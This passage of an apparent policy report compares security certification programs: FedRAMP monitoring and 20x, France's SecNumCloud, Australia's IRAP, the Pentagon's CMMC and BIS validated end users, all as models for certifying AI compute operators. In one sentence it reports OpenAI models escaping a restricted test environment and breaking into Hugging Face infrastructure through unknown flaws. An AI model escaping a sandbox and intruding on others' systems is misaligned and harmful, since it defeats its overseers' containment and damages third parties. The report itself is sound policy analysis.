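No public evidence shows that FedRAMP's routine reports have exposed an intrusion. In the 2023 email theft, a customer detected and reported it, using its own detection rule and a log it had paid extra for. The emergency directives are more likely to expose intruders, because they make providers examine specific equipment for signs of a known attack. FedRAMP collects the results for agencies, but there is no public count of how many providers found anything.

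There is equally little evidence on repair times. Microsoft's GCC High had been in use for more than four years when FedRAMP's reviewers found basic problems with its scanning and repairs, so any monitoring it had received had not fixed them.

Finding more flaws may not lead to faster repairs. Dudley (2026) reported in ProPublica on a May meeting at Microsoft about flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had found in the company's code. In April, the model had found 90 critical bugs and 141 important ones in SharePoint, and it was finding bugs faster than engineers could patch them. At a company in this position, more frequent checks would mostly add to the list of unpatched flaws. The best argument for FedRAMP's new rules is that they direct engineers' limited time to the flaws an attacker could reach.

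Slow repairs are also becoming more dangerous. SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026) reports that in 2026 OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They exploited previously unknown flaws, which a scan for cataloged flaws would have missed. A two-month cycle is hard to justify when attackers work at this speed.

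### Frequent checks and the burden of reading them

Coalfire welcomes the move away from monthly scans but says critics worry that providers will rush to meet the reporting requirements without becoming more secure. That could happen. Software can check thousands of machines a day at little extra cost, but people have to interpret the results, and agencies were already struggling with monthly reports.

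To reduce the reading, FedRAMP advises agencies to let software filter the data and, in most cases, to look only at overdue and accepted flaws rated N3 or higher. This saves a great deal of time, but it makes the provider's own ratings very important. If a Class C provider finds an exploitable flaw that is reachable from the internet, it has four days to reduce the risk if it rates the flaw N4, but 48 days if it rates it N2, and most agencies will never look at a flaw rated N2. FedRAMP warns that reckless or deliberate misrating will count against a provider's certification, but someone has to notice it first. Assessors could re-rate a random sample of flaws at each yearly assessment and report how often they disagreed with the provider, which would take far less effort than reading everything.

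The scale would also need to change for AI data centers, because it measures harm only to government agencies. A flaw that exposed only an AI lab's model weights could be rated N0. A certifier of compute operators would have to rate flaws by the harm to any customer, and probably ask the labs how bad losing their weights would be.

The new reports could eventually show whether monitoring works. Each must record when the provider detected a flaw, finished evaluating it and reduced the risk, so FedRAMP could calculate typical repair times for each class and track them from year to year. FedRAMP already plans to publish how quickly providers answer its test emails. Publishing repair times as well would give buyers much more information, provided that assessors had checked the ratings behind them.

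## FedRAMP 20x and automated evidence

FedRAMP 20x replaces most of the written description of a service with automated tests of the running system, and it lets providers apply without a sponsor. The General Services Administration announced it in March 2025, and FedRAMP opened it beyond pilot participants in the summer of 2026. FedRAMP designed it for software that runs on another provider's approved cloud. Operators that own their servers can't use it yet.

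### What a provider submits

A Key Security Indicator states a security outcome in a sentence or two, such as "Modifications to the cloud service offering are logged and monitored." FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) relates that indicator to nine of the older controls. The provider decides how to achieve the outcome and how to prove it. In the second pilot, according to the same document, each provider had to keep a short summary of its goals for every indicator, with clear pass or fail criteria and a list of the resources it would test.

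The rules FedRAMP (2026) published in June set how much automation each class needs. The table also includes the time and cost estimates that FedRAMP publishes for new applicants.

| | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests per indicator | Optional | 1, recommended | At least 2 | At least 4 |
| History of test results | Optional | Recommended | 6 months | 18 months |
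| Test by a FedRAMP-recognized assessor | Optional | Required | Required | Required |
| Estimated time | Under 2 months | 3 to 6 months | 6 to 12 months | Not yet available |
| Estimated cost | Under $10,000 | About $100,000 | About $200,000 | Not yet available |

A new service can still qualify without a history if its tests are in place and it agrees to keep the record from then on. Its first certificate would therefore be based on much less evidence than the table suggests.

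Providers must supply key parts of the package as JSON, a format that software can read, so an agency's tools could compare many services automatically. They share the package through their own website, usually called a trust center. FedRAMP used to keep most Low and Moderate packages in one central repository, and it cited the risk, complexity and cost of running the repository when it proposed the change. An agency can now see recent results instead of a year-old document. But it depends on the provider to keep the site working and the old results intact, so assessors have good reason to keep copies.

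### One indicator, two kinds of evidence

The indicator on passwordless login requires secure passwordless methods where feasible. Elsewhere, users need a strong password plus a phishing-resistant second factor, such as a physical security key. FedRAMP relates the indicator to 17 older controls. Sixteen of those are on the Rev5 list for Class C, where the provider has to address each separately.

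FedRAMP doesn't prescribe the tests, so the scripts below are examples of what a provider might write.

| | Written description (Rev5) | Automated evidence (20x) |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider states | A paragraph for each control, for example that all administrators log in with a second factor | Every account uses a passwordless method, or a strong password and a phishing-resistant second factor |
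| What supports it | The assessor reads the plan, interviews staff and tests some accounts | One script lists every account and the login methods it allows. Another searches the login records for weaker methods |
| What the reader sees | "Implemented" | Pass or fail, the number of accounts that failed, and the results of earlier runs |
| When a lapse would show | Possibly not until the next yearly assessment | At the next run |

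Cloud platforms already sell tools that produce this kind of evidence. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, directs customers to its login service, which supports security keys, and to a tool that detects when a system's settings have changed from the intended ones.

Prosecutors in the Accenture case say that multi-factor authentication was missing. A script that queried the login system would have detected such a gap, but only if whoever ran it pointed it at the live system.

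The indicators are still changing. The pilot version had a separate indicator for phishing-resistant login, but the final rules keep that requirement only as the fallback in the passwordless indicator. FedRAMP also merged four training indicators into one. A certificate from the pilots therefore reflects slightly different requirements from a new one.

### The assessor's new job and the missing sponsor

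Under Rev5, the assessor tests controls one by one. Under 20x, according to FedRAMP's *Phase 2 Pilot Assessment*, the assessor checks the provider's information and vouches for its quality, and FedRAMP then uses that material to judge the service's overall security. In practice, the assessor has to read the provider's code to check whether a test covers every account and whether its definition of failure is strict enough.

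FedRAMP (2026) reported after its second pilot that assessors valued working closely with providers but weren't sure how deeply they had to test. Providers still hire and pay their assessors, so a provider can push for lighter testing when the standard is unclear.

FedRAMP processes 20x applications itself, and its *Choosing a Certification Type* says that they need no agency contract or sponsor. The lack of a sponsor requirement removes a major obstacle for small providers, but it also removes the sponsor's review, so FedRAMP's capacity to review packages matters more.

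### The two pilots

The first pilot tested 20x at the Low level. FedRAMP received 26 complete submissions between 30 May and 18 August 2025, according to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*. It had finished reviewing 13 of them when the pilot ended on 30 September, and then a government shutdown stopped reviews until mid-November. The first four approvals, for Flock Safety, Infusion Points, Meridian Knowledge Solutions and Vanta, came in July (FedRAMP 2025).

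FedRAMP's timeline lists 13 approvals in fiscal 2025, while the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *FedRAMP Signals Acceleration of Requirements for Machine-Readable Packages in the Rev5 Process* counts 12 through the end of 2025. One provider may have been included in only one of the counts. By either count, about half of the applicants had approval when the pilot closed, and most of the rest were waiting for a reviewer.

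In August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) said that the 26 services submitted were more than the old Joint Authorization Board had processed in its last four years combined. But this compares submissions received with work finished, and the board examined its packages in depth, while the 26 submissions were all at the lowest level.

The second pilot tested the Moderate level from November 2025 to March 2026. It was open only to companies that had passed the first pilot, AI services that FedRAMP had prioritized, and makers of compliance tools and trust centers. It received 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP granted the first approvals on 6 March and six more by 27 April.

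By November 2026 about 14 services held pilot certificates at this level, which suggests that most or all of the applicants eventually passed. Neither recap reports a rejection. The applicants may have been strong, but without a reported rejection the pilots give little evidence of whether 20x can screen out weak ones.

### Where 20x stood in late 2026

The Consolidated Rules for 2026, published in June, turned the pilots into a permanent path. According to FedRAMP, applications opened on 3 August for Class A and on 31 August for Classes B and C. On 2 November FedRAMP announced the first full Class C certificate, for the AI search company Perplexity. The announcement came about nine weeks after Class C applications opened, although Perplexity must have started preparing earlier.

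Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, counted seven services in Class A the next day. Another 12, including Google's Gemini for Government, held pilot certificates in Class B, and about 14, including ChatGPT, held them in Class C. No service had a full Class B certificate or had reached Class D. Nearly 100 more products had started the process, including some from Anthropic and Cisco.

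Only eight of about 34 certificates were based on the final rules. Seven of the eight were in Class A, which doesn't require a FedRAMP assessment. Perplexity was the only company that had completed the whole process.

The pilot certificates are still valid. In July, FedRAMP dropped the 12-month limit on them but told holders to show progress toward the full rules at quarterly meetings or face revocation. Since 21 October, the Marketplace has marked these certificates as pilots, according to FedRAMP's changelog.

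In mid-November, the front page of the FedRAMP Marketplace showed 559 services, of which 39 (about 7%) were certified under 20x. That total is well below the 662 services in the July email test, so the two counts probably cover different sets of services.

### How a SOC 2 report counts

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm examines a company's security controls. A Type II report covers how well those controls worked over a period of months. Many commercial cloud companies already have one because their customers ask for it.

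Under the June rules, a provider can enter Class A with a SOC 2 Type II report from the past 12 months. A FedRAMP Rev5 assessment or one from GovRAMP, a similar program for state and local governments, also counts. The provider must submit the complete report and explain how it meets seven Key Security Indicators, including those on passwordless login, encryption and network traffic. FedRAMP warns that "see SOC 2 report" is not a helpful explanation. The estimate of under $10,000 assumes the company already has the report, so it excludes the accountants' fee.

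FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0022 Leveraging External Frameworks* (2026) rules out reciprocity with any class above Class A, which it describes as suitable for pilots with little or no risk. A provider has two years from its first listing to schedule an assessment for a higher class. Once it has a federal customer, it has 12 months to begin moving up (FedRAMP, 2026).

FedRAMP acknowledged public concerns about the quality of SOC 2 audits but accepted the audits anyway, because agencies already relied on them for trials and the strict assessment comes later. This is a reasonable way to use a weak audit if the time limit holds. But agencies may come to depend on a Class A service within two years, as they did on GCC High, which would make the limit hard to enforce. It is also unclear how much providers value the credit, since no one in the first pilot wanted to reuse an existing audit.

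### How much of the speed comes from automation

FedRAMP estimates that Class C costs $200,000 and takes 6 to 12 months, about a tenth of the cost and less than half the time planned for a traditional approval. Automation is only one possible reason for the difference.

The applicants were unusually easy cases. FedRAMP's (2025) standard for the first pilot required services to run on a cloud it had already approved and to consist mainly of that cloud's ready-made components, so the host had already done the work on buildings, power and hardware. When it introduced the second pilot's participants, FedRAMP (2025) attributed the speed of Meridian, which makes training software, to a small team with a "relatively simple product infrastructure and footprint."

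Compliance software was also the largest category in the first pilot. Vanta and Paramify, both participants, sell it, and Paramify used its own product to prepare its application. Writing automated compliance checks is these companies' business, so their results are weak evidence of how long an ordinary provider would take.

Removing the sponsor also saves time, independently of automation. The government's final review became quick without automation too, with Rev5 reviews taking less than 30 days by September 2025. People still had to read the packages even when the evidence was automated. Reviews in the second pilot went faster when the provider used a consistent data format, defined failure clearly and explained what each piece of evidence was for.

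Review capacity could still become a bottleneck. FedRAMP finished 13 reviews in the four months after the first pilot opened for submissions, or about three a month. At that pace, reviewing the nearly 100 products in process would take around two and a half years. FedRAMP may review products much faster in future, since it was also clearing its Rev5 backlog during those months and has since planned to hire.

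The savings from automation should be clearest after approval, when scripts replace the yearly rush to update documents. Participants in the second pilot welcomed that change. Measuring the savings will take a few years of data on upkeep costs from ordinary providers. A better test of approval speed will come when larger companies with older systems apply.

### What automated checks cannot see

The Rev5 control list for Class C has 19 controls on buildings and equipment, 10 on staff and 12 on the hardware and software supply chain. An operator that owns its hardware would have to meet most of them itself. FedRAMP links none of the seven indicators required at Class A to a physical control, and links them to staff and supply-chain controls only through training.

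Software can help with some of this, for example by comparing the list of people who entered a data hall with the list of people allowed in. Checking whether someone held the door open for a colleague, or whether the person using a badge is its owner, requires a visit.

Microsoft's digital escort arrangement would probably have passed an automated check of accounts, because the login records would have shown only the cleared US citizen who entered the commands, not the engineer in China who supplied them.

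Hardware is harder to check with scripts because they usually rely on data that a machine reports about itself, and a machine that someone has tampered with may report false data. A chip that someone has removed from the building returns no data. An inspector could find it missing by comparing purchase records with a physical count, but a script that tests only the machines on its list would report no problems.

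The same limit applies to software. With automated evidence, repeating a check every day takes little effort, but someone still has to decide what to check. A script could easily have caught Microsoft's overdue signing key, but only if Microsoft had included its consumer sign-in system in the test.

### Class D and operators that own their hardware

FedRAMP intends Class D for systems whose failure could cause catastrophic harm, including loss of life. FedRAMP's *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D*, from September 2026, proposed a pilot for at most ten services, each of which would already need a full Class C certificate. It also proposed new indicators on foreign ownership, control or influence over the provider. Under a later draft, providers would track these ties and each agency would decide whether they were acceptable.

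In 2025, FedRAMP director Pete Waterman expected the pilot at this level to focus on hyperscale infrastructure, MeriTalk reported. The proposal instead limits the pilot to "cloud-hosted" services, which run mainly on another company's cloud. "Self-hosted" services, whose provider is responsible for the physical machines, are on a separate track, which is limited to developing rules for now.

A neocloud that owns its servers counts as self-hosted even if it keeps them in another company's building. One that resells a certified hyperscaler's capacity would count as cloud-hosted, so the company with less control over the hardware has the easier path. FedRAMP said it had put off the "rare services that operate their own physical infrastructure" to help the majority sooner. That made sense for office software, but compute operators commonly run their own hardware.

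FedRAMP plans to include self-hosted services of every class in its 2027 rules and hopes to reuse the commercial certificates that data centers already hold. It will work directly only with providers that have a Rev5 certificate in Class C or D and at least 15 agency uses on record. Others can send public comments. Rules written this way would probably suit the large clouds better than neoclouds, most of which have no government customers.

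The Class D pilot has slipped to January 2027, according to *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open* (2026), a post by Lazarus Alliance, a firm that advises applicants. FedRAMP now expects to offer Class D by August 2027, but it will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on 11 June. An operator that owns its hardware and misses that date may have no way to apply until the self-hosted rules are ready.

Until then, the rules appear to let such an operator use a SOC 2 report to seek a Rev5 Class A certificate, which needs no sponsor. But the operator would soon have to move up to a higher class, which usually requires a sponsor under Rev5.

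### Which GPU clouds hold a certificate

No specialist GPU cloud appears to have FedRAMP approval. Spheron's *FedRAMP GPU Cloud for AI* (2026), a buyer's guide from July, reviewed nine of them, including CoreWeave, Lambda, Crusoe, Nebius and Together AI, and found none with approval. Spheron competes with these companies, but it says that it lacks approval too. None of the nine was among the services that the Marketplace front page listed as recently added in mid-November.

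CoreWeave has made the most public progress toward federal authorization. In October 2025, CoreWeave (2025) announced a federal division and said it would pursue FedRAMP. Nine months later, Spheron still described it as pursuing approval. The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026) reports that CoreWeave is also working with the defense contractor Leidos to run its platform in data centers that already hold their own accreditation for classified work.

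Agencies that need GPUs under a FedRAMP certificate therefore go to Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Oracle. Spheron says that these GPUs are scarce at the highest FedRAMP level, and that only Oracle names specific GPU servers within its approved service. Agencies more often use AI through a finished product or a hosted model. FedRAMP has encouraged this by limiting the faster review it opened for AI in August 2025 to conversational services for federal workers, starting with ChatGPT (FedRAMP, 2025).

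A chatbot's certificate covers the service that agencies use, but not the data centers where the company trained the model, which may belong to an operator with no certificate. FedRAMP also doesn't help an AI lab choose between specialist GPU clouds, because the Marketplace currently doesn't distinguish careful operators from careless ones.

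## Programs in France, Australia and US defense contracting

FedRAMP approves services centrally, lets providers pay their own assessors, and has only recently begun to ask who owns a provider. France, Australia and the US Defense Department each chose differently on at least one of these points. France won't approve a cloud service for its most sensitive data if a company from outside Europe controls the provider. Australia ran a central list of approved services and closed it in 2020. The Defense Department let its contractors vouch for their own security for years. In July 2026, it suspended a plan to require outside certification, four months before the requirement was due to start.

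### France's ownership test

ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, answers to the prime minister and grants cloud services a qualification called SecNumCloud. According to the version history in ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), the agency published a draft standard for comment in July 2014 and the first version it applied in December 2016. Services that qualified in 2025 had to meet version 3.2, from March 2022.

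A provider hires an approved evaluation firm to test its service and report to ANSSI, which decides whether to approve it. Like FedRAMP, ANSSI approves individual services rather than whole companies. For example, ANSSI (2025) issued separate decisions for the French provider Cloud Temple's infrastructure and platform services.

The evaluation firms used to use different assessment methods. LSTI, for example, had its own, which ANSSI had validated. ANSSI has since published a single method for all of them, and LSTI's *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards* says that the new method takes more audit time. A single method should avoid the inconsistency that FedRAMP's providers complained about, but it probably makes each assessment more expensive.

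Many of the requirements, such as access control, network isolation and physical protection of buildings, would be familiar to a FedRAMP applicant. More unusually, the standard limits how much of a provider non-European companies may hold, and requires the provider to protect customers' data from non-European laws. The main worry is US law, which can compel an American company to hand over data it controls even if the data is stored in Paris. An assessor could find no fault with that company's security, because the company would be obeying a valid order.

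Encryption solves only part of this problem. If the customer holds the keys, a provider can't give a foreign court readable copies of stored data. But a server normally has to decrypt data to compute on it, so an operator that runs an AI model usually has some way to access the model weights.

### Who qualifies, and how long it takes

Few providers are qualified. ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering* describes Orange Business as joining a select group that includes OVHcloud and 3DS Outscale. Cloud Temple and S3NS, a Thales company, bring the total to at least five providers of general cloud services.

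S3NS is the most interesting case because it runs Google's cloud technology. Thales and Google announced their partnership in 2021, and S3NS won its qualification about four years later, on 17 December 2025. Orange and Capgemini also announced a venture in 2021, called Bleu, to offer Microsoft services in the same way. ActuIA reported that they expected Bleu's approval in the first half of 2026. Both periods include the time to build the service, so the review itself takes less time. A foreign company entering this market through a French partner should still plan on several years.

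According to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*, S3NS controls operations, data storage and access, and can inspect Google's source code. ANSSI (2025) attached conditions to the approval. The French test therefore covers who owns and runs the service but doesn't require French technology, and S3NS still depends on Google to write sound software and keep updating it. A witness at a 2026 hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, said that ANSSI was finding more and more attacks that came through suppliers, including cloud providers. An ownership test does little to prevent such attacks. A European-owned GPU cloud would still run on American chips.

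SecNumCloud qualification is valuable because the government has created demand for it. ANSSI says in a leaflet for providers that French policy requires public bodies to use SecNumCloud services for sensitive data. Cloud Temple told another Assemblée nationale hearing that everything it sells is either qualified or going through qualification. A provider that expects protected demand has a better reason to pay for an assessment than a small FedRAMP applicant hoping some agency will buy. The policy also leaves public bodies with fewer services to choose from.

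### The dispute over the European scheme

France wanted similar rules in the EU's planned cloud certification scheme, EUCS. Earlier drafts would have reserved the highest level for providers free of non-European control. The Netherlands and some other member states opposed this, as did industry groups that feared it would shut out Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Several large European companies, including Airbus, Orange and Deutsche Telekom, wanted to keep the requirement, but a 2024 draft dropped it.

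Supporters were right that foreign legal orders are a real risk and that no technical control removes it entirely. But EU governments disagreed about how much the risk mattered, and many depended on the companies that the rules would have excluded. Governments can agree on a technical standard much more easily than on a list of trusted owners. France could keep its stricter test because it didn't need anyone else's consent.

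### Why Australia closed its list

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, used to certify cloud services itself and publish them in the Certified Cloud Services List. In July 2019 it commissioned an independent review. Brendan Sargeant, a professor at the Australian National University who had been a senior official at ASD's predecessor, led it, according to InnovationAus' *ASD closes cyber accreditation program*.

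The review made four recommendations: closing the certification program and writing new guidance with industry, expanding and improving the program for accredited assessors, setting up forums with industry, and changing procurement rules to match. The Digital Transformation Agency, the government's technology office, published them in a joint statement with ASD. ASD stopped certifying on 2 March 2020. It dropped applications under way and voided existing certificates that summer.

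Australia abolished the central decision to remove bottlenecks and confusion, according to iTnews' *ACSC steers govt cloud security path as market opens up*. FedRAMP later kept its central decision but made the review shallower.

Under the new system, an assessor from the Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP) examines the provider and writes a report. Each agency reads the report and decides for itself whether to use the service. In a later FAQ, Australian Signals Directorate (2025) confirmed that accredited assessors must do this work, except for top secret cloud services, which ASD's own staff assess. The government therefore kept its scarce experts for the cases where a mistake would do the most damage.

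### What Australia gained and lost

Providers no longer have to wait for one office, and if a weak report misleads one agency, that agency's decision doesn't automatically bind the rest of the government. Misiewicz (2020), in *What the cloud certification model means for you*, called the old program a gatekeeper for companies that wanted government contracts and wrote that the change promised to open the market.

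But agencies lost a decision they could rely on. The law firm Clayton Utz wrote in *ASD presses "delete" on the Cloud Certified Services List* that the list had offered something of a "safe harbour". State governments had relied on it too. Crown Law's *Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) closes Cloud Services Certification Program (CSCP)* reports that Queensland agencies commonly made ASD certification a minimum requirement in their contracts. Those agencies had to find another test when the list closed.

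The new system can also take more work in total. If 20 agencies want the same service and each spends 40 hours on the assessor's report, they spend 800 hours in total, compared with the 480 hours FedRAMP spent on Microsoft's GCC High, one of its hardest cases. If they spend only a few hours each, the total is lower, but nobody has read the report closely. There is no obvious reason why Australian officials would be more diligent than the US officials who left FedRAMP's packages unopened.

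Although the list has closed, buyers still use it as a reference when choosing a provider, according to Macquarie Government's *Cyber Security*. Macquarie was the first Australian company on the list, so it has a reason to promote the list. Still, it is plausible that a busy official would prefer an out-of-date list to a long report.

Macquarie says that buyers also refer to the Hosting Certification Framework, a separate government scheme for companies that host government data. It covers who owns and controls the company, while the IRAP assessment covers security. A provider with a good IRAP report can therefore still do badly on ownership, and buyers can tell whether the problem is ownership or security.

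### Self-declared security in US defense contracting

About 200,000 companies supply the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War). Many of them hold "controlled unclassified information", which isn't secret but which the government wants protected, such as technical data about weapons. Since 2016, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), the department has required companies with this information to meet 110 security requirements. Companies agreed to them by signing contracts, and for years the department mostly took their word that they complied.

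Contractors reported 248 cyber incidents between March 2015 and June 2018, which prompted an audit by the Defense Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog. The auditors selected 26 companies but could evaluate contracts at only nine, according to *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), a summary by the defense trade association NDIA.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) found that all nine contractors it examined had problems with basic security measures, such as using a second factor at login, enforcing strong passwords, and finding and fixing known vulnerabilities. Inside Defense reported that the military services and defense agencies had no process for checking whether contractors had taken these measures.

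Nine companies are far too few to show how common the failures were. The finding about the department was more serious, because it meant that false or careless declarations by other companies would usually go unnoticed too.

The first attempt to fix this, starting in late 2020, obliged contracting officers to verify that companies had implemented the requirements. However, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) noted that the rule applied only to new or extended contracts. The Justice Department, with help from the inspector general's office, has also investigated contractors' compliance claims as possible fraud. These investigations give companies a reason to be honest, but investigators can pursue only the cases they hear about.

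### How CMMC was meant to work

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), created in 2020, was the department's plan to check contractors' claims. Companies complained that the first version was too complex and expensive, so the department simplified it. The final version has three levels, which depend on how sensitive the company's information is:

- Level 1 covers 15 basic requirements. The company assesses itself every year.
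- Level 2 covers the 110 requirements. Most companies need an outside assessment every three years, and the rest may assess themselves.
- Level 3 adds 24 requirements for the most critical information, and government staff do the assessment.

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. The department began putting CMMC into contracts on 10 November 2025, starting with self-assessments. Outside certification at Level 2 was to follow a year later. Secureframe, citing the department's analysis, says that about 95% of Level 2 companies would have needed outside certification.

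Level 2 has an unusual weakness in that the assessor a company hires also issues its certificate, without government review. A private body, The Cyber AB, authorizes the assessors and hears appeals. The department said in the 2024 rule that it could not take on the risk or workload of managing the system directly (Federal Register, 2024). Omitting government review avoids FedRAMP's queue for final review, but it also removes the official who could question a weak report.

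### What it cost small firms

GAO reports official estimates of $4,042 to $117,768 for an assessment, depending on its type, not including the cost of the security itself. In a statement supporting the suspension, Kelly Loeffler, the head of the Small Business Administration, said that the program affected more than 100,000 small businesses and that compliance costs approached $600,000, according to GovConWire. If the top figures described the same company, which they may not, the assessment would be about a fifth of the total, similar to the share in FedRAMP's 2016 estimate.

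A company that spends heavily to meet the 110 requirements is mostly paying for something its contract already required. Dropping the outside assessment doesn't reduce that cost unless the company also stops meeting the requirements. Some small firms were therefore probably discovering how much it cost to meet obligations they had already accepted.

### Too few assessors, or too few ready companies

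By December 2025 The Cyber AB had authorized 92 assessment firms, and 633 people held the assessor qualification, 290 of them as lead assessors. Companies that sell compliance services have exaggerated the shortage. One of them, CyberSheath, put demand at 118,000 companies and calculated that each of the 83 firms then authorized would have to complete about 118 assessments a month. That assumes every company needed a certificate by November 2026, but the requirement would have arrived contract by contract over several years.

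Even so, there are too few lead assessors. Certificates last three years, so 118,000 companies would need about 39,000 assessments a year. If each assessment needs one lead assessor, each of the 290 leads would have to finish more than two a week, all year.

In *CMMC Bottleneck*, the compliance firm ISI calculates that assessors had capacity for 1,496 assessments in one month and used only 8% of it. ISI attributes this to too few companies being ready for assessment, which pushes assessors into advisory work and practice assessments. But CyberSheath, another compliance firm, said that assessors were booking six to nine months ahead. Both firms profit from telling companies to start preparing now, so neither number deserves much weight.

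The two accounts are compatible if companies were slow to prepare and much greater demand for assessments was still to come. By ISI's own figure, assessors could do about 18,000 assessments a year, or 54,000 in a three-year cycle, enough for less than half of the 118,000 companies. In May 2026, experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) said that the program needed thousands of assessors.

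Private assessors are supposed to be able to expand with demand, but two things held them back. Each firm had to pass a government security assessment of its own before it could work. In December 2025, 14 firms were waiting for that assessment, and another 14 had passed it but still needed authorization. Firms also had to hire and train people before they knew how many customers they would have.

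GAO found that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials said that this was outside their control and that they could waive the requirement if necessary. GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the program. In March 2026 it recommended that the department plan for such problems, and the department agreed.

### The suspension

On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the outside certification phase and gave a task force 60 days to review the program. *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026) said that compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defense work. Officials were also told to remove outside certification from solicitations, and from existing contracts at their next renewal or amendment, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). Self-assessments and some government-led assessments continue.

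The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told a conference that more than half supported the pause, according to *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026). Davies said that "compliance doesn't equal security" and criticized checks that capture a single moment. Davies also said that CMMC neglected factory machinery because it focused on protecting information. These criticisms are reasonable, but they would apply at least as strongly to a self-assessment every three years. Assessment firms asked how the department would now prove that contractors follow the rules, and Davies acknowledged that this was unresolved.

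The responses only partly supported the official reason for the pause. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* describes a Federal News Network investigation of internal summaries covering 997 responses, 509 of them from defense companies. Respondents often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, paperwork and uncertainty over which information they had to protect, and some cited the assessor's fee. Clearer labels on government documents could reduce some of these burdens without giving up outside checks.

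In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. According to Hive Systems, these included clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security frameworks, and possibly a narrower restart of outside certification. None had been approved, and there was no new start date.

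The department has therefore gone back to relying mainly on the method that failed in 2019, though companies must now make more formal declarations. They still seem to overrate themselves. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two industry surveys from August 2026, which found that contractors' confidence was rising while their ability to prove compliance lagged behind. CyberSheath, which ran one of the surveys, had an interest in finding a gap.

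The suspension also hurt the companies that got certified first. CyberSheath counted 431 certificates around the time the program began, and the companies holding them lost much of the advantage they had paid for over uncertified competitors. If the department sets another deadline, many contractors will remember this and wait to see whether it holds.

### How the three programs compare

The table describes CMMC as the department designed it, before the suspension.

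| | France (SecNumCloud) | Australia since 2020 | US defense (CMMC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | ANSSI | Each agency | The hired assessor at Level 2, the government at Level 3 |
| Who pays | The provider | Usually the provider, while each agency pays for its own review | The contractor at Level 2 |
| Small firms | High entry cost, but protected demand | No central queue, but each agency needs persuading | Need a certificate to win many contracts |
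| Is the owner judged? | Yes, within the same qualification | Yes, in a separate scheme | No |

The provider pays for the assessment in all three programs, which gives the assessor an incentive to please its client. The programs differ in who makes the final decision. ANSSI can refuse a service despite a favorable report, and an Australian agency can do the same for its own use. At CMMC's Level 2, the decision of the assessor hired by the client is final unless someone appeals.

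Small firms fared worst where the requirement covered the most companies. France can set a demanding standard because it needs only a handful of qualified providers. CMMC applied a lighter standard to more than 100,000 companies, and the cost became a political problem before outside certification was mandatory. The number of compute operators is closer to the French case, with a few hyperscalers and somewhat more than 100 neoclouds, so 20 or 30 competent assessors might be enough if they knew AI hardware.

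Australia's separation of ownership from security is the most useful approach for compute, because customers disagree about which owners they trust. An American lab and a French ministry could both rely on the same finding that an operator's servers are well protected, but they would probably disagree about whether an American parent company makes the operator more trustworthy or less. The US government already makes this kind of judgment when it approves foreign buyers of AI chips as validated end users. If a single certificate covers both security and ownership, as France's does, other buyers may not be able to tell which one led to a refusal.

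## The US Validated End User program for data centers

The closest existing attempt to certify AI compute operators is an export control program. In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, began letting data centers abroad apply to become validated end users, so that American exporters could ship them advanced AI chips without getting a license each time. BIS added detailed security requirements in a January 2025 rule, but four months later it announced that it would not enforce that rule. The program's design is therefore fairly complete, but there is very little experience of how it worked in practice.

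### What an operator had to show

BIS already had validated end users in China and India, including the Chinese operations of AMD, Applied Materials and Boeing. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, 2024) opened the status to data centers in any country where imports of advanced AI chips from the US required a license, except those under a US arms embargo, such as China. Eligible countries included the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Each authorization covered specific sites in one country. An operator could move chips between its own approved sites, but needed further permission to pass them to anyone else.

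Either the operator or an exporter that wanted to supply it could apply. The application had to include:

- the data center's current and potential customers, unless the law prevented the operator from naming them
- any business ties to organizations on US sanctions and export blacklists
- physical security at each site, and the rules for which employees could enter the building or log in
- a cybersecurity plan that followed NIST standards, with plans for logging, staff vetting and reporting incidents
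- the network's layout and the companies that provided it
- a plan for keeping banned technology and vendors out of the supply chain
- an account of how much computing power each use would need.

Much of this would be familiar to a FedRAMP applicant, except the customer list and the account of computing power. FedRAMP is designed to protect federal data and covers little about who else rents the machines. BIS asked for these two items because it was worried that an operator might rent chips to someone who couldn't legally buy them.

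BIS also considered whether the host country had given the United States assurances that the technology would be used safely and securely, and it told interested operators that their government would need to contact the Commerce and State Departments. This resembles FedRAMP's sponsor requirement, since an operator with excellent security could still go without authorization if officials didn't act. But a government that wants AI data centers has more reason to help than a US agency has to sponsor a cloud service.

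### Review by four departments

A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments decided on each application. According to BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, approving an operator required a unanimous vote, while removing one required only a majority.

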